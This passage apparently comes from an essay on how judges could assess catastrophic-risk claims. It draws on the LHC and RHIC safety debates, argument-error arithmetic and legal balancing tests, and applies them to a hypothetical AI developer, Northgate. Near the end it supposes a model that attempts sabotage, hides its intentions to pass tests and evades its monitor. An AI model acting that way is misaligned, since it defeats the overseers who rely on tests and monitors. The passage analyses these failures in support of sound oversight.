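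But few people have done this work from inside a developer. Rein reviewed the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI within five months, and Redwood Research supplied a person for each of METR's two investigations at OpenAI. By late November, METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire all had agreements with OpenAI, while at least ten states were suing it. A judge in one of those cases could hardly appoint any of the four without one side objecting. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

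The best-informed people mostly work for the developers, and what they know goes out of date quickly once they leave. A physicist who retired from CERN in 2005 could still have judged the LSAG report three years later, but someone who left an AI company three years ago would know little about how it monitors its agents today.

Courts can probably find better experts on AI than they could on particle physics, even though the public gets less from the AI experts. METR and Apollo see only what a developer allows because they have no power to demand more. A judge has that power and could use it to get access for an expert who has never worked inside the company.

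In Northgate's case, the judge could appoint a security engineer to reconstruct the six missed attempts and a statistician to review the tests, both without ties to AI developers. The judge would need someone from the small group of AI evaluators only to assess whether the model would behave the same way outside a test. Before appointing that person, the judge should ask what agreements they have with Northgate, who pays them, and whether they expect to need Northgate's permission for their next project.

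## What a claim of negligible risk is worth if the argument may be wrong

Suppose Northgate's safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, and the experts find no mistake in it. The judge still has to decide whether to believe that figure, because of the problem of argument error. Experts sometimes miss mistakes, and the chance that they missed one here is probably much greater than one in a million.

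### The formula

The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a formula for it in *Probing the Improbable*. A report can only state the chance of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full chance has two parts:

chance of disaster = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

An argument is sound only if its theory is good enough, its model fits the situation and its calculations are right. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody then knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had a good theory but an incomplete model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

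Suppose Northgate's theory has a 99% chance of being good enough, its model 97% and its calculations 99%. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 95% that the whole argument is sound. Suppose also that the risk would be one in a thousand if the argument were unsound. The first part of the formula then comes to about one in a million, and the second to 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The total is about fifty times the figure in the report. Northgate could hardly reduce it by refining its estimate, because even a stated risk of one in a trillion would leave the total about the same.

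Uncertainty about a very low risk estimate tends to raise it, because a figure of one in a million can fall by at most one in a million but could rise by much more. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. In one example, their method turns a stated risk of one in a billion into one in a million. A reader who thinks the method has a 90% chance of being wrong should still estimate the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure.

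### How often arguments fail

Nobody knows how often safety reports contain serious mistakes, so *Probing the Improbable* uses error rates from other fields. Journals had retracted about 63 in every million biomedical papers, but in one statistical model the rate would rise to between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, although patients' lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors.

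These rates are only a rough guide, since a rounding mistake seldom overturns a conclusion and a collider report gets more checking than a drug chart. But they suggest that assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic.

Johnson uses the rates more boldly in his later chapter, where he suggests that CERN's assessment has a one in 10 or one in 100 chance of containing an error. He says this chance mostly determines the upper limit on the collider's risk. That is correct for an upper limit, but it treats every error as if it made destruction certain. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so a useful estimate also needs the chance of disaster if the argument fails.

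That chance is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues worked out how low it would have to be for the LHC. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept a risk of 1,000 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk from a flawed argument would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They saw no basis for such confidence and concluded that the LSAG report should not be the final word.

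The 0.15% may be easier to reach than they thought. Giddings and Mangano had assumed, in the critics' favour, that the LHC would make black holes, which requires extra dimensions of a particular kind. Even if the rest of their argument were wrong, a disaster would still require those dimensions to exist. A physicist could have tried to estimate how likely that was, and such an estimate would have made CERN's report stronger.

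### Adding a second argument

A developer can reduce argument error by finding a second argument for the same conclusion. Suppose Northgate adds one that also has a 95% chance of being sound, and that the risk is one in a million if either argument is sound. How much the second argument helps depends on whether both would fail for the same reason.

| Northgate's case | Chance that every argument fails | Total risk |
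|---|---|---|
| One argument | 1 in 20 | 51 in a million |
| Two arguments that fail independently | 1 in 400 | 3.5 in a million |
| Two arguments that share an assumption with a 4% chance of being wrong | about 1 in 25 | 41 in a million |

In the last row, each argument still has about a 5% chance of failing, but most of that chance comes from the assumption they share. The second argument therefore removes only a fifth of the risk, although it looks like extra protection. The table also keeps the risk at one in a thousand when every argument fails, but a judge might reasonably put it higher after two have failed.

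Giddings and Mangano layered their paper in this way, arguing first from evaporation, second from electric charge, and third from growth rates and stars. The first two arguments draw on related physics, but this helps CERN. If black holes don't evaporate, they probably keep their charge too, so the second argument gets stronger when the first fails. The third relies mostly on how fast a black hole would pull in matter and on what astronomers had observed.

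Plaga tried to defeat the first and third layers with a single assumption, that a black hole could evaporate slowly. The reply cast serious doubt on his numbers, but he was right to look for an assumption that could undermine more than one layer.

### The dispute over the Brookhaven figures

Physicists had given probabilities for an earlier collider, RHIC at Brookhaven. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) considered collisions between heavy nuclei in space. If these made dangerous strangelets, some would end up in stars and blow them up. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often, so Dar and colleagues concluded that a collision had less than a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of making a dangerous strangelet. RHIC would collide gold nuclei about 20 billion times a year, so its chance of making one was below 2 in a billion per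 year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

Their claim that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years came from the same arithmetic, because a yearly risk limit of 2 in a billion adds up to one over that time. If the true risk were at that limit, the Earth would have about a 63% chance of being destroyed within those 500 million years.

The limit also depended heavily on its assumptions. Dar and colleagues assumed that a strangelet would survive hitting other nuclei if it moved at less than a tenth of the speed of light. In their formula the limit varies with the cube of that speed, so if the true threshold were ten times lower, the limit would be a thousand times weaker. In 2000 Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, wrote that this assumption appeared to be the weakest point in the argument. Other assumptions would have strengthened the case for RHIC's safety. If collisions between iron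 nuclei were as good at making strangelets as collisions between lead nuclei, the limit would be about a hundred billion times stronger.

For the LHC's heavy-ion collisions, Dar and colleagues found a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller than for RHIC's, which puts the upper limit on the chance of catastrophe at roughly one in 10,000 per year. They advised finding better arguments before the LHC ran. *Probing the Improbable* counts about 30 steps in their reasoning and notes that if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing. That is about 150,000 times their ten-year limit on the chance of catastrophe at RHIC.

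Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked whether the limit would be reassuring even if it were right. A two in 100 million chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths, and Kent thought nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but people who assess other hazards do much the same. British guidance on radioactive waste, for example, told operators to keep reducing the yearly risk to the people most exposed until it was below one in a million. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with this policy, the yearly risk of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵, and far lower if future generations counted.

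Kent accepted that the true risk from RHIC might well be zero, but argued that people who rely only on an upper limit on the risk should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare that limit with the chance of a large asteroid wiping out humanity, perhaps one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry killing 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everybody dies of something.

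Brookhaven's defenders had a better answer, which combined the limits from nature with the theoretical case against strangelets. But Kent noted that the two were not independent. The limits also relied on theoretical assumptions, so a mistake in the theory could weaken both, as in the last row of Northgate's table.

Kent also made a mistake. For years his paper overstated by a factor of two the weakest limit that Jaffe and colleagues had given. The correct figures were one in 10,000 in their first version and one in 100,000 in the revision, not the one in 5,000 and one in 50,000 that later accounts repeated. Kent corrected the figures in 2015 after Johnson asked about them, and the correction did not affect his argument.

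### Why CERN gave no probability

CERN's physicists avoided this kind of dispute over the LHC by not publishing a figure. During a 2008 talk at the laboratory, a colleague told John Ellis that he had "very wisely" not pronounced the word "probability". "Absolutely," said Ellis. Johnson, who found the recording, also reports that Ellis contacted the astronomer Martin Rees after Rees put the risk at no more than one in 50 million. Rees gave him a statement saying that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

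This silence was defensible, because the public tends to read an upper limit on a risk as an estimate, and a made-up number can be worse than none. According to a later interview, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to proceed with the first atomic bomb test if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably invented the figure and that it was "far, far too large".

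Leaving out the number does not remove the chance that the argument is wrong, though. "No conceivable danger" sets the first part of the formula to zero but leaves the second part unchanged. CERN could have stated its confidence in each layer of its argument, and what would follow if that layer failed, without giving a single overall probability that the Earth would be destroyed.

### What happens to the legal tests

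Argument error causes trouble for judges because several legal tests multiply a probability by a loss. American courts often judge whether a precaution is worth taking by comparing its cost with the chance of an accident times the harm it would do. Johnson applied this test to the LHC. If the loss of the Earth is infinite and the chance is zero, the expected loss is zero and the collider can run. If the chance is one in a trillion, the expected loss is infinite and no discovery could justify running the collider. Both numbers are fair numerical readings of Giddings and Mangano's phrase "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

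The formula makes this worse for a defendant, because it rules out a probability of zero. Some chance of a mistake in the safety argument always remains, so treating the loss as infinite would forbid every project that anyone had linked to the end of the world.

Putting a finite value on the loss keeps the expected loss from being infinite, but the answer then depends on guesses. Richard Posner's calculation for RHIC, as Johnson reports it, used benefits of $2.1 billion, costs of $1.7 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance over ten years of a disaster that would cost $500 trillion. This gave a net loss of $100 million. Posner had valued a life at $50,000 and admitted plucking the yearly research benefit of $250 million "out of the air". When Johnson changed the value of a life to $35,000 and the yearly benefit to $350 million, he got a gain of $1.1 billion.

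Johnson seems to have left out Posner's doubling of the loss to allow for future generations. With the doubling, the gain is about $950 million, so Johnson's point still holds. But a judge could reach almost any result by choosing the inputs. For example, valuing each living person at $5 million, a figure economists have taken from wages in dangerous jobs, would raise the expected loss from $500 million to $30 billion.

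The balancing test for a preliminary injunction similarly favors the plaintiff. Halting the LHC would have idled thousands of people and delayed discoveries by years, but the harm on the other side is the death of everyone on Earth. Johnson observes that discounting that harm for its low probability seldom changes the balance. The case then depends on whether the plaintiff has raised "serious questions". If the mere possibility of an undiscovered mistake were enough, every plaintiff would win, so the judge needs a particular reason to doubt the safety argument.

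In *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & O. Ry. Co.* (1946), the Sixth Circuit, an American appeals court, came close to saying that the odds do not matter. A railway in eastern Kentucky wanted to stop a coal company from removing the coal pillars that held up the company's mine. Judge Simons described the alleged danger as one to the railway's property and its freight and passenger traffic. Equal numbers of experts had testified for each side.

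The trial judge had refused to stop the mining. He found that the ground might well slip, but doubted that a slip would damage the railway, which could protect itself fairly cheaply or claim money afterwards. He thought a landslide striking a passing train was too great a coincidence to count as probable. The appeals court agreed that the odds were against such a disaster, but reversed his decision because money cannot make up for lost lives.

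Taken literally, the court's refusal to "gamble with human life" treats a death as an infinite loss. But slipping ground is a familiar danger, and the trial judge had found it possible and even probable; only the timing was unlikely. The ruling therefore better supports stopping a recognised danger with uncertain victims than stopping a danger that may not exist. In an 1892 case that Johnson also discusses, a New York court refused to stop blasting that had already damaged the property next door, because a ban would have ended all public improvements in the city. The court told the neighbour to come back with better evidence.

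### The objection from invented threats

If a tiny chance of an enormous loss were enough to stop a project, anyone could stop any project by inventing a large enough disaster. Johnson warns that frivolous objectors could use such a rule to halt any science too complicated for a layperson to follow.

Ord and colleagues answer that most actions have no plausible way of destroying the world. Dropping a pencil might somehow do it, but so might not dropping it, and the two chances cancel out because we have no reason to think one is more likely than the other. The argument is weaker against a critic who has thought of a mechanism, because that gives a reason to fear one choice more than the other.

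A judge can apply the same formula to such a critic's warning, which is also an argument whose theory, model or calculations may be wrong. Plaga's warning depended on the LHC making black holes, an unusual theory of how they radiate, and an extreme value for one parameter. Wagner's 50% estimate wasn't based on any model. The German judges' demand for a coherent, checkable account has a similar effect, because it requires critics to present an argument before anyone has to estimate its chance of being right.

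Kent gives a more practical reply to people who fear that strict limits on risk would make progress impossible. He argues that more theoretical work and a cautious series of early experiments could probably have greatly lowered the upper bound on the risk from RHIC, so demanding better evidence need not mean banning experiments. He accepts that some interesting experiments would be delayed or never happen, and that stopping research also carries a small chance of a large loss, because research may lead to discoveries that save many lives.

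### Questions for an AI developer

A judge could start by asking which of the developer's arguments are independent. Suppose Northgate says there is only a 1% chance that its model would attempt sabotage, and that its monitor caught 99% of the attempts staff told the model to make in tests. Multiplying the 1% chance of an attempt by the 1% chance that the monitor misses it gives a one in 10,000 chance of undetected sabotage. But a model that hid its intentions well enough to pass Northgate's tests might also be able to evade the monitor. If it always could, the monitor would add nothing and the chance would be one in 100. Northgate would do better with a safeguard that is less likely to fail for the same reason, such as keeping the model off the servers it could damage, though a model good at hacking might get around that too.

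The judge could then ask which earlier safety claims have failed. By 2008 physicists had twice changed their main argument about black holes, and Anthropic has already had to revise published conclusions about its models. A developer could list every claim in its earlier safety reports and mark those it later withdrew or weakened. If Northgate had withdrawn 2 of 40 claims, the judge could start from a 5% chance that a new claim is wrong. Like a journal's retraction rate, this figure would probably be too low, because it counts only the mistakes that someone found.

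AI developers can also test a method for estimating catastrophic risk by comparing its predictions of smaller accidents, if it makes any, with what happens. *Probing the Improbable* recommends this check, which CERN had little chance to use on black holes. Suppose Northgate's method predicts one minor unauthorised action a year and the company's records show twelve. The judge would then have good reason to distrust the method's estimate of a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

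It would also help to know which version of the argument people relied on when they approved the model. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly because of the first Brookhaven review. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought a new authorisation after the physicists revised that review, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version.
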